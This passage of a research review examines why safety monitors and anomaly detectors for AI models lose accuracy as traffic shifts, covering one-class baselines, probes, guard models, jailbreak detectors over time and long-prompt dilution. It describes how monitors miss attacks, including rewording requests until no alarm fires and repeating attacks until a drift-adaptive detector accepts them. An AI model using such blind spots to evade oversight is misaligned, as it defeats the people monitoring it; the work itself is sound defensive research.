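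Dragoi and colleagues computed the AUROC for each year separately and then averaged the results, so mixing years with different score levels cannot explain the fall. An AUROC of 20 per cent means that an attack scored below a normal connection about four times in five. Reversing the score would have given 80 per cent, so the data still held information that separated the two groups, but the old baseline ranked them in the wrong order. By 2014 normal traffic looked very different from normal traffic in the training years, and attacks had come to resemble that older traffic. One likely cause is that DNS requests, which look up the addresses of websites, grew from 4 per cent of traffic in 2013 to 37 per cent in 2014. Nearly nine in ten connections to these decoys were attacks, so traffic on an ordinary office network might change less.

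A baseline can stop ranking bad cases above normal ones when every input shifts by the same amount. Suppose normal cases have the values 9, 10 and 11, bad cases have the values 6 and 14, and the score is the distance from 10. The bad cases score 4 and the normal ones at most 1, so the AUROC is 1. If every value then rises by 4, the normal cases move to 13, 14 and 15 and score 3, 4 and 5. The bad case that was at 6 moves to 10 and scores 0, while the other moves to 18 and scores 8, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. Moving the centre to 14, the new average of the normal cases, restores it to 1.

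A linear probe would have kept its ranking here, because adding 4 to its input adds a constant to its weighted sum. The same change can therefore make a probe trained on labels need only a new threshold, while a one-class baseline also gets the ranking wrong.

AUROC can fall because the reference set is out of date or because the data no longer contain the information needed to tell normal from anomalous cases, and the fall looks the same either way. In the small example, only the reference set was out of date. Cao and colleagues largely recovered this kind of loss on their factory images by rebuilding the reference set.

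Random noise, by contrast, destroys information. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated updates to a language model by adding random noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that a classifier trained on labelled examples used to detect toxic comments. The classifier's AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team monitoring confidence might have missed the failure.

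The disturbance was probably much larger than the turn of about 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. That noise has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, which is a turn of about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they added the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because adding the same vector moves all the scores of a linear classifier almost equally. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high while ranking fails, but it is weak evidence of how much damage a real update does.

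### A new definition of normal

In both kinds of failure described so far, people still agree on which cases are bad, but sometimes they change their minds. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier of unsafe prompts, out of their main comparison because the list of hazards had changed between releases. The same prompt could be acceptable under one list and a violation under the next.

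The invented detector from earlier scored 100 harmless and 10 bad cases from 1 to 4, with its threshold at 4. Suppose the operator now forbids a behaviour that appears in five of the harmless cases that scored 3. The scores don't change, so the detector raises the same six alarms. But there are now 15 bad cases and it misses 11 of them, so the false-negative rate rises from 60 to 73 per cent. The AUROC nevertheless improves, from 0.873 to 0.914, because the reclassified cases had fairly high scores. Statistics computed from inputs, activations or scores can't reveal the change, because all of these stayed the same, so someone has to label cases again under the new rules.

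More often the rules stay the same, but acceptable behaviour takes a form that is missing from the reference set. *When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a normality shift and notes that detectors then flag valid new cases as anomalies. This might happen in the first week after a coding assistant starts using a new tool. The result is a threshold failure, a ranking failure or both, but the old data cannot be used to decide whether the new pattern is acceptable, so that requires a separate judgement.

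Some detectors use persistence in place of that judgement. The one in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) monitors data over time and classifies an unfamiliar pattern as normal once it forms a large enough cluster. This is reasonable for a machine that has settled into a new way of operating, but riskier for a system that faces attackers, because they can repeat an attack until the detector classifies it as normal.

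### Changed or worse?

In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) tested whether an operator can spot a stale model by checking if new data look unfamiliar. They used a neural network for radio receivers, which estimates how the surroundings distort a signal on its way from a phone to a base station. The true distortion is unknown when the network is in use, but phones regularly send pilots, which are signals that the receiver knows in advance.

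Darabi and colleagues compared three monitors. One hides a quarter of the pilots from the network, has it estimate the distortion at those pilots, and compares the estimate with what the receiver observed, after allowing for noise. The other two are drift detectors, which detect unusual activations or inputs. The researchers set all three to raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time in one familiar radio condition, then ran them in simulations of ten conditions at many noise levels.

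One condition was new to the network but harmless, with errors between 0.99 and 1.09 times those in the familiar condition. The activation detector flagged 59 per cent of the time windows there. Yet it missed the real loss of accuracy when a phone in familiar surroundings moved at 60 km/h, which raised the error by as much as 2.7 times. The input detector flagged 43 per cent of windows in a condition where the network did better than usual, and only 13 per cent in one where it did much worse. The overall alarm rates were:

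| Monitor | Error at least 1.5 times the familiar level | Error at most 1.2 times the familiar level |
|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Unusual activations | 58% | 34% |
| Unusual inputs | 38% | 31% |

The input detector was almost as likely to raise an alarm when nothing was wrong as when something was. Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor's alarm rates to 96 per cent in harmful conditions and 8 per cent in harmless ones. But it also raised the drift detectors' alarm rates in harmless conditions, to 60 per cent for activations and 53 per cent for inputs, because more data make any real difference easier to detect, including a harmless one.

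These figures come from a single simulated run with a small network, and they measure the network's own accuracy, not that of an anomaly detector monitoring it. The study also shows that whether performance gets worse depends on how it is measured. When Darabi and colleagues used the hidden-pilot error to switch between the network and a conventional method, the average error fell, but the receiver failed to decode 33 to 39 per cent of data blocks, against 16 to 17 per cent for the conventional method alone.

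The mismatch between novelty and harm has a geometric cause, which Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, isolated in classifiers of chest X-rays. A classifier's last layer responds to only a few directions in the space of activations. The researchers moved the activations along directions that this layer ignores, which changed none of the 18 outputs by more than rounding error. A drift detector on the activations raised an alarm in all six tests, while a detector on the outputs raised none. In two other networks, they added a constant to the outputs and left the activations unchanged. The larger offsets made the predicted probabilities less accurate and set off the output detector every time, but the activation detector raised no alarm.

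Unfamiliar data can still be worth investigating. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* covers the arrival of COVID-19 in hospital X-rays and finds that monitoring a model's performance is not a good way to detect such a change. A hospital would want to know about a new disease even if its classifier's accuracy had not fallen. But novelty is poor evidence that a detector needs refitting, and an operator who relies on it will refit some detectors that work and keep some that have failed. The problem is worse for a one-class baseline, because its anomaly score measures novelty. If its alarms double, the count alone cannot show whether bad behaviour has become more common or normal behaviour has changed.

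A more direct test is to run cases known to be harmless or bad through the detector and count the errors. Shire and Kim compared the two approaches on their probes. A general statistical test for any change in the scores of stored harmless prompts caught 97 per cent of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, but it cleared only 54 per cent of the others. A check that used the same prompts to estimate the false-positive rate at the threshold caught 92 per cent and cleared 90 per cent. Stored prompts work for this check when the model has changed, but if the users have changed, the operator needs fresh harmless cases because the stored ones no longer represent the detector's inputs. In either situation, measuring missed detections also requires known bad cases.

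## The argument from cameras to AI monitors, premise by premise

The evidence of seasonal drift comes from cameras. Applying it to monitors of AI models takes an argument, which runs as follows:

1. A learned baseline covers only the conditions present in its reference set.
2. After fitting, conditions change in ways that have nothing to do with what the detector should catch.
3. The anomaly score responds to those changes.
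4. Monitors of deployed AI models are like the camera detectors in all three respects.
5. So the baselines of AI monitors go stale too.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because premises 1 to 4 imply that scores will move, but not that they will move far enough to make a baseline stale. The argument therefore also depends on the size of each effect.

### Premise 1: the limits of the reference set

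For some scores, the first premise is true almost by definition. One rule that Johnston and colleagues tested uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active on any one input. The rule counts the active features that never appeared in the trusted examples. A harmless request on a new subject can raise that count just as a harmful one can.

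Scores based on distance have a similar weakness. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* describes a monitor that looks at how a language model's activations change from one layer to the next. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the score for each layer as

s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖

where δ is the change in activations at that layer, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on calibration data, taken dimension by dimension. Dividing by σ magnifies deviations in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs, which is where misbehaviour stands out most. But a dimension may also have a small σ because the calibration data came from a narrow range of conditions. Suppose one dimension depends on the language of the conversation, and nearly all the calibration data is in English, so σ is 0.1. A harmless shift of 0.5 then counts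 as 5 standard deviations. With a mixture of languages and a σ of 0.5, it would count as 1. The score can be most sensitive to exactly the conditions that the reference set left out.

The main objection is that an AI company has far more varied data than a single camera collects in February, so its reference set may already include whatever comes next. The best evidence for this comes from Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), who in *Trust The Typical* fitted a one-class detector to about 40,000 safe, general-purpose English prompts and tested it on harmful text in 14 languages. On one benchmark, its AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. However, the harmless test cases came from a held-out part of the same English collection. A detector that treated all non-English text as anomalous would also have passed, so we can't tell from this result how a harmless question in Korean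 would score.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested monitors on safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They started with a guard model, a language model trained on labelled conversations to tell safe from unsafe ones. They added a one-class baseline to its score. This baseline is the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation's activations from those of safe training conversations. Before the test, they set each monitor's threshold to flag 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations.

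| Monitor | Safe Swahili conversations flagged | Unfamiliar misbehaviour detected |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili conversations added to the baseline | 7.6% | 44.8% |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, here one trained on safe conversations. The right-hand column averages over seven kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from the training data, such as lying about a failed software tool.

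Broad data does work, and twenty examples removed most of the false alarms. But someone had to anticipate Swahili, and the false-alarm rate of 7.6 per cent is still well above the intended 1 per cent. Varied training data also helped the labelled guard models unevenly. Feng and colleagues trained them on six of the seven kinds of misbehaviour and tested them on the seventh. Training one model on all six helped a good deal when the seventh was scheming or hidden tool use. For most of the other kinds, it did little better than pooling the detections of separate models, each trained on a single kind.

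### Premise 2: changes unrelated to harm

The second premise is harder to establish than the weather case suggests. In the weather case, a warm quay is not evidence that somebody has fallen into the water, so an alarm caused by warmth alone is clearly false.

A change in how people use an AI model can bring new harms along with new harmless cases. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that participants used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics over time and asked it more questions about health and mental health. Most of these conversations may be harmless, but bad answers about health can hurt people in ways that bad answers about spreadsheets cannot. If alarms increase after such a shift, some may be correct, and an operator who refits the baseline to silence the alarms will lose the correct ones too.

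The premise is strongest for changes such as weekends and tax deadlines, and weakest for new capabilities. An agent that gains access to a payment system will produce harmless but unfamiliar sessions from the first day, and it will also have new ways to lose people's money.

### Premise 3: whether the score responds

A detector trained only on normal data has no examples of which differences matter. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a monitor for bank transactions, most of which take place in business hours. The monitor may learn to treat payments outside those hours as a sign of fraud, and customers who start paying bills in the evening will then set it off. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that leading methods failed to identify anomalies effectively when the normal images changed in appearance.

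The objection is that engineers can design an anomaly score that such changes don't affect. *Red PANDA* (2022) proposes labelling the attributes the detector should disregard. For a detector of unusual cars, one such attribute might be the angle of the photograph.

Cao and colleagues don't use such labels. They artificially alter the lighting and background of normal images, find the directions in which the features move, and shrink any unusually large deviation along those directions back to its normal level. To avoid erasing real defects, they measure the deviation in each patch of the image and take the median. A change of lighting affects nearly the whole image, while a defect affects a small part, and a defect covering less than half the patches can change the median only by a limited amount.

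Something similar might work for text. A change of language affects every sentence of a coding session, whereas one malicious command affects very few. But misuse that runs through the whole conversation would look like a change of lighting, so the correction could remove it too.

Both approaches depend on predicting what will change. Cao and colleagues' correction does not help with a change of viewpoint, which they did not simulate, so the detector then needs images from the new position. A score that ignores a change may also ignore anomalies, a problem already raised for the one Aalborg model that showed no drift. The guard model that flagged no safe Swahili conversations might classify Swahili conversations correctly, or it might be unable to detect harm in them. We cannot tell which from the Swahili test set, because it contained only safe conversations.

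### Premise 4: whether AI monitors are alike

One-class baselines for language models exist and work moderately well. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted them to the activations of six models on safe inputs. One of their methods groups the safe examples into clusters and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, using only the features that are most often active. On the five larger models its AUROC was between 0.856 and 0.937, against 0.972 to 0.993 for a linear probe trained on labelled examples. That gap may help explain why companies mostly deploy probes. But as we saw, a probe's threshold also comes largely from harmless traffic, so the first premise applies to the threshold.

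The Swahili result shows that a baseline on a language model can react very strongly to a harmless change. But that change was abrupt and artificial, so the result is not evidence of how quickly ordinary use drifts.

A language model produces different activations when people bring it different conversations, even though its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same between updates. The Aalborg detectors' weights also stayed fixed while the harbour changed. The common objection that a deployed model doesn't change between updates is therefore right about the model, but it applies equally to the detectors.

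Fixed weights also do not guarantee fixed behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that a model's output probabilities fluctuate between identical requests because the hardware and the other requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic. They sent a short prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the online addresses where providers offer their models. At six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. Their method does not distinguish a new model from new software or hardware. A company monitoring its own model should know about most such changes, but a customer monitoring another company's model may not.

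Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Its marks showed no trend over the three months, which supports the objection about ageing. But daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in its average marks. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use less computation when their servers are busy. They tested only one model on one problem, and they measured the quality of its answers, not its activations.

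### What plays the part of the seasons

The users' daily lives are the closest equivalent of weather. In its Economic Index report for June, Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations rose from around 35 per cent of chats with Claude on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply.

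Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, found similar rhythms in 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and conversations about relationships peaked on Valentine's Day. But on phones, health was the most common topic at every hour and in every month, so the inputs to a monitor of phone conversations might change less than the inputs to a monitor of desktop ones.

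Among the cycles that affect AI use, school terms are the closest in length to a season. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that US messages to ChatGPT about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week during term and stay above 180 million in summer. These messages also increase on Sunday evenings.

A lasting shift can easily be mistaken for a seasonal one. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Winter holidays explain some of the fall in coursework. According to PPC Land, a news site that covered the report, coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday and by 5 points where they were not. Part of the remaining fall is probably due to an influx of casual users, who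 will not leave when term starts.

Other studies found similar changes. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that the share of programming fell over the nine months while that of society, culture and history rose. They also cite an analysis in which non-work messages rose from 53 to 73 per cent of ChatGPT messages in a year. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing made up a third to a half of monthly conversations for much of 2023 and early 2024, and that conversational and personal topics then grew. OpenAI reports that multimedia, its fastest-growing use, now makes up 7.8 per cent of messages. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 grew by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

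Researchers disagree about whether trends in usage come from individuals changing their habits or from new people arriving. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes the trends among Bing Copilot users to differences between people who started at different times. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found large changes within individuals. Between users' first three active months and their last three, the share of conversations in which they expressed themselves, rather than asking a question or requesting a task, rose by 10 to 16 percentage points. People who had joined in different years changed at the same time. If an operator keeps a separate baseline for each user, changing habits would make existing baselines stale, but new arrivals would not.

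None of these usage studies measured a monitor's scores, and nobody has yet linked weekends, the school year or the growth of personal use to a change in false alarms.

### How much a change of topic could matter

A little arithmetic limits how large the link could be. The overall false-positive rate is a weighted average,

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where w is each topic's share of harmless conversations and f is the false-positive rate within that topic. If the rates within topics stay the same and only the shares change, F cannot grow by a larger factor than the fastest-growing topic does. A rise in personal conversations from 35 to 50 per cent can therefore multiply false alarms by at most 1.43, and only if every false alarm comes from a personal conversation. With invented but more plausible rates of 2 per cent for personal conversations and 0.5 per cent for the rest, F rises from 1.03 to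 1.25 per cent.

A small topic can grow by a larger factor. Suppose tax questions grow from 0.5 to 4 per cent of conversations, and the monitor flags 10 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everything else. F then rises from 1.05 to 1.36 per cent.

No such limit applies to a kind of conversation that was missing when the engineer set the threshold. If 2 per cent of traffic switched to a language that the monitor flags 98.4 per cent of the time, as in the Swahili test, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would become almost 3 per cent. Weekly and yearly cycles in familiar topics are therefore probably a smaller danger than new kinds of conversation. The calculation would understate the danger from these cycles if weekend conversations differed from weekday ones on the same topic.

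### Where AI use differs from weather

Weather patterns and school terms recur each year, and a reference set needs only one full week to include a weekend. Model releases instead cause abrupt changes that don't follow a cycle. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found a marked rise in the variety of topics after the release of GPT-4o, and there is no reason to expect users to go back to their earlier habits a year later. Releases are easier to handle than weather in one respect, because the company chooses the date and can test its monitors beforehand.

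A season also changes every frame, whereas a change in use often affects only some conversations. When Swahili speakers start using a model, the English conversations don't change. A new reference set can correct for a shift that affects every case, as it did for Cao and colleagues, but no single correction of that kind works for a mix of old and new traffic. The operator has to add the new cases to the baseline and keep the old ones.

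The largest difference is that people who want to misuse a model can adapt to the detector, unlike the weather. They can reword a request until it raises no alarm, then share the wording. The monitor's scores for harmful requests then fall while harmless traffic looks the same, so checking the false alarm rate doesn't reveal the problem. The outdoor camera studies had no counterpart to this, so their results may understate how quickly a monitor starts to miss misuse.

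### What would settle each premise

Each premise calls for a different measurement:

1. Fit baselines to equal numbers of conversations drawn from one day, one week, one month and one year of a model's traffic, and run them all on the following year. If false alarms stay level for the baseline fitted to a whole year, broad data is an adequate answer to the first premise.
2. Have people label random samples from each month for harm as well as topic. If the amount or kind of harm changes along with the topics, the changes are not unrelated to what the monitor should catch.
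3. Freeze a baseline and its threshold, and compare false-positive rates across hours, weekdays, terms and releases. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, requires about 2,300 independent harmless conversations from each period. Known bad cases should go through the monitor under the same conditions, to check that a steady score is not simply insensitive.
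4. Run one-class baselines and labelled probes side by side on the same live traffic for at least a year, along with a fixed set of stored conversations. If scores change on live traffic but not on the stored set, the users have changed. If they change on the stored set, the model or the system that runs it has changed. The operator would also need to state the acceptable error rates in advance.

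## Detectors when the inputs change and the model does not

A deployed model's weights stay the same between updates, but what its users ask changes. To measure how this affects a detector, researchers need prompts with known dates, and most public collections of attacks don't include dates. The most complete evidence from dated prompts comes from 2023 and concerns a detector trained on labelled examples.

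### Ten months of attacks

For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a language model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. They trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using labelled examples from the first month, and ran it unchanged on the following nine. Its false-negative rate, averaged over 28-day windows, rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

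An average window contains about 360 jailbreaks, so the detector went from missing about one per window to about 20. Those 20 may not be independent, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse 74 texts, each combined with many different harmful requests. A few texts that became popular late in the year could account for most of the misses.

The pace of the drift is also partly simulated. Piet and colleagues did not know when people had used each text behind these 3,000 prompts, so they drew ten texts for each day from archived snapshots of a website where users voted on jailbreaks. On average, half the draws favoured texts with the most votes and half favoured those gaining votes fastest. Most of the remaining jailbreaks came from online forums with their real dates.

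The data probably also make the detector's task easier than it would be in practice. The harmless queries come from WildChat, while nearly all the jailbreaks come from websites and forums, so a detector can partly separate them by style. The study assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector, and it covers only single messages that people wrote by hand.

Piet and colleagues tested what happens when attacks change suddenly, using two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the data. Even when retrained every week, the detector caught only 10 per cent of the first kind and 14 per cent of the second, counting only attacks that produced harmful answers. A second system, which they call active monitoring, checks whether the wording of a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests. It caught 51 per cent of the first kind and 79 per cent of the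 second.

Active monitoring was less accurate on the familiar attacks, missing 4.1 per cent of the successful ones at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. But its performance stayed constant over the ten months, because it responds to a prompt's effect on a model, which changes less than its wording.

### Retraining every week, month or two months

The researchers retrained the first detector on all the new prompts, labelled either by people or by the detector's previous version. Both methods started with a month of human-labelled data and retrained the detector weekly. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, both cut the false-negative rate from about 4 per cent (give or take about 2 percentage points) to 0.3 per cent.

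Monthly retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as weekly retraining. In the last month of data, both versions caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks, while the original detector caught 94.5 per cent.

The interval mattered more when the first detector was trained on only a week of human-labelled data. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period.

| False-positive rate | Source of new labels | Never retrained | Every week | Every month | Every two months |
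|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | People | 95.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 0.3% | The detector | 95.5% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| 1% | People | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1% | The detector | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |

The retraining interval made almost no difference when humans labelled the data. When the detector labelled the data itself, longer intervals gave worse results, and at a 1 per cent false-positive rate every schedule did worse than not retraining the detector. An outdated detector mislabels some new attacks as harmless, and the next version learns those mistakes. Piet and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

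The design closest to an activation probe was a small classifier on top of a language model whose weights stayed fixed. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it caught 96.4 per cent of jailbreaks without retraining, 99.9 per cent with weekly retraining on human labels, and 95.6 per cent with weekly retraining on its own labels. How often to retrain therefore depends on where the labels come from as well as on how fast the attacks change.

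### False alarms on harmless traffic

All these comparisons hold the false-positive rate fixed, so they cannot show whether false alarms would have increased if the threshold had stayed the same. Piet and colleagues plot the original detector's false-positive rate over time but do not give the values. They report an increase only in false negatives and describe both error rates as "relatively low".

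There was too little data to detect a small change in the false-positive rate anyway. A 28-day window contains about 1,800 harmless queries, so a rate of 0.1 per cent produces about two false alarms, and double that rate would produce about four. The study is good evidence that a fixed detector starts to miss new attacks, but weak evidence on whether its baseline of harmless use goes out of date.

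Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, provide better evidence on false alarms, although they compare collections of prompts rather than dates. They set thresholds for a 5 per cent false-positive rate using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written. These are the results for three of the five detectors, on four language models:

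| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

MTK is the closest of these to a one-class baseline. At each layer, it measures where a prompt's activations lie relative to stored harmless and harmful examples. An isolation forest then scores how unusual the resulting pattern is. The linear probe is trained on labelled examples, and HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of a tendency to refuse.

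With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent, but most of the rates were higher. Setting MTK's threshold on equally few ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the small sample was not the main cause. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, the two collections of real users' prompts, than from Dolly to either.

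Setting new thresholds on ToxicChat lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent. But its average detection rate across twelve families of attack fell from 96.5 to 57.0 per cent on Llama-2, and the linear probe's fell from 95.4 to 70.5 per cent. Much of the original detection had depended on a threshold low enough to flag about a fifth of harmless traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues limited the false-positive rate to 1 per cent, no detector that reads the model's internals caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks on average.

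Detection can change abruptly with the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11 per cent of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4 per cent, and all of them at 7.6 per cent. If harmless traffic drifts a little and the operator moves the threshold to keep the false-positive rate steady, the detector could start or stop catching a whole family of attacks.

Curated instructions differ from real conversations much more than one month of traffic is likely to differ from the next, so these figures do not predict what would happen in a month. They also do not apply to every change in harmless prompts. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds using general prompts as the harmless traffic, then tested the probes on ordinary coding prompts. Each of the 13 probes in the main comparison flagged between 0.1 and 1.9 per cent of the coding prompts. The probes were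 trained on ordinary traffic from another Google service, which may have made them less sensitive to the change of subject.

Operators could instead use a second monitor to watch the detector's scores for drift, but that monitor needs a baseline too. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested one that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. On more varied traffic, it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong recalibrated it on representative data. This experiment used one classifier and 3,768 prompts. Another test, labelled "temporal", introduces a batch of known jailbreaks at a chosen moment instead of following prompts by date.

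### Longer prompts and conversations

Harmless prompts can also change in length. Kramár and colleagues trained all their Gemini probes on labelled examples of cyberattack requests. They trained most of them on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), then tested them on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, on long prompts containing a harmful request, and on multi-turn conversations, some of which became harmful only gradually. The table gives error rates for five of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model the researchers instructed to judge the same prompts.

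| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
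| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first probe scores every token and averages the results. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/900 of the weight in that average, so the probe missed nearly all the long attacks. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the surrounding text still diluted the signal.

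Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids dilution, but longer harmless prompts then have more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each position in a harmless prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt would then trigger a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59 per cent of the time. One probe that used maximum scores flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts. The same shift to longer prompts can therefore make one detector miss attacks and another raise false alarms.

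The researchers' solution was the rolling attention probe, which takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it did nearly as well on long ones as an attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. In this case, changing how the probe combined evidence across tokens removed most of the need for new training data.

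Multi-turn conversations remained difficult even though the training data included some. The rolling attention probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The estimates for harmless conversations are rough. The published percentages all match whole numbers out of 61, which suggests that only 61 harmless conversations were tested and that each one changes the result by 1.6 percentage points.

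Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to the language model. The combination had a lower overall error than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped. Google has since deployed misuse probes informed by this work. The tests compare kinds of prompt rather than prompts from different dates, so to estimate how soon a probe would go stale, we would also need to know how quickly users' prompts are getting longer.

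### A baseline fitted to easy questions

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested one-class baselines after a deliberate change in harmless inputs. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of a set of "Alice-like" names and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The detector was meant to flag when a model was using the unreliable rule.

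The researchers fitted each baseline to activations from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They tested it on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A normal test case therefore differed from the reference set in difficulty, content and name, and none of these differences should cause an alarm.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the average over all the detectors tested and the score of the best one, chosen after seeing the results. Some of these detectors had access to unlabelled test data. Dashes mark tasks on which Llama did not learn to behave differently for the two sets of names, so there was nothing to detect.

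| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | – | – |
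| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The change from easy to hard questions probably does not explain all the low scores. Johnston and colleagues measured AUROC only on hard questions, so there is no score on easy questions to compare with. Plots of Mistral's activations, which EleutherAI published with its first results, suggest that some detectors failed for a different reason.

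The population questions ask whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants, and those about smaller cities count as harder. In a middle layer of the model, one direction separated correct answering from the unreliable rule, and another separated the easy reference questions from normal hard ones. The change in difficulty had moved the activations, much as a change of season alters a camera's picture, but the anomaly was still distinguishable. On the sentiment task, the detectors did badly with little sign of drift. Plots of the same layer showed no clear gap between easy and hard questions, or between normal and anomalous answers.

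In a follow-up, EleutherAI found that performance depended strongly on how far apart the two kinds of behaviour lay:

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1.

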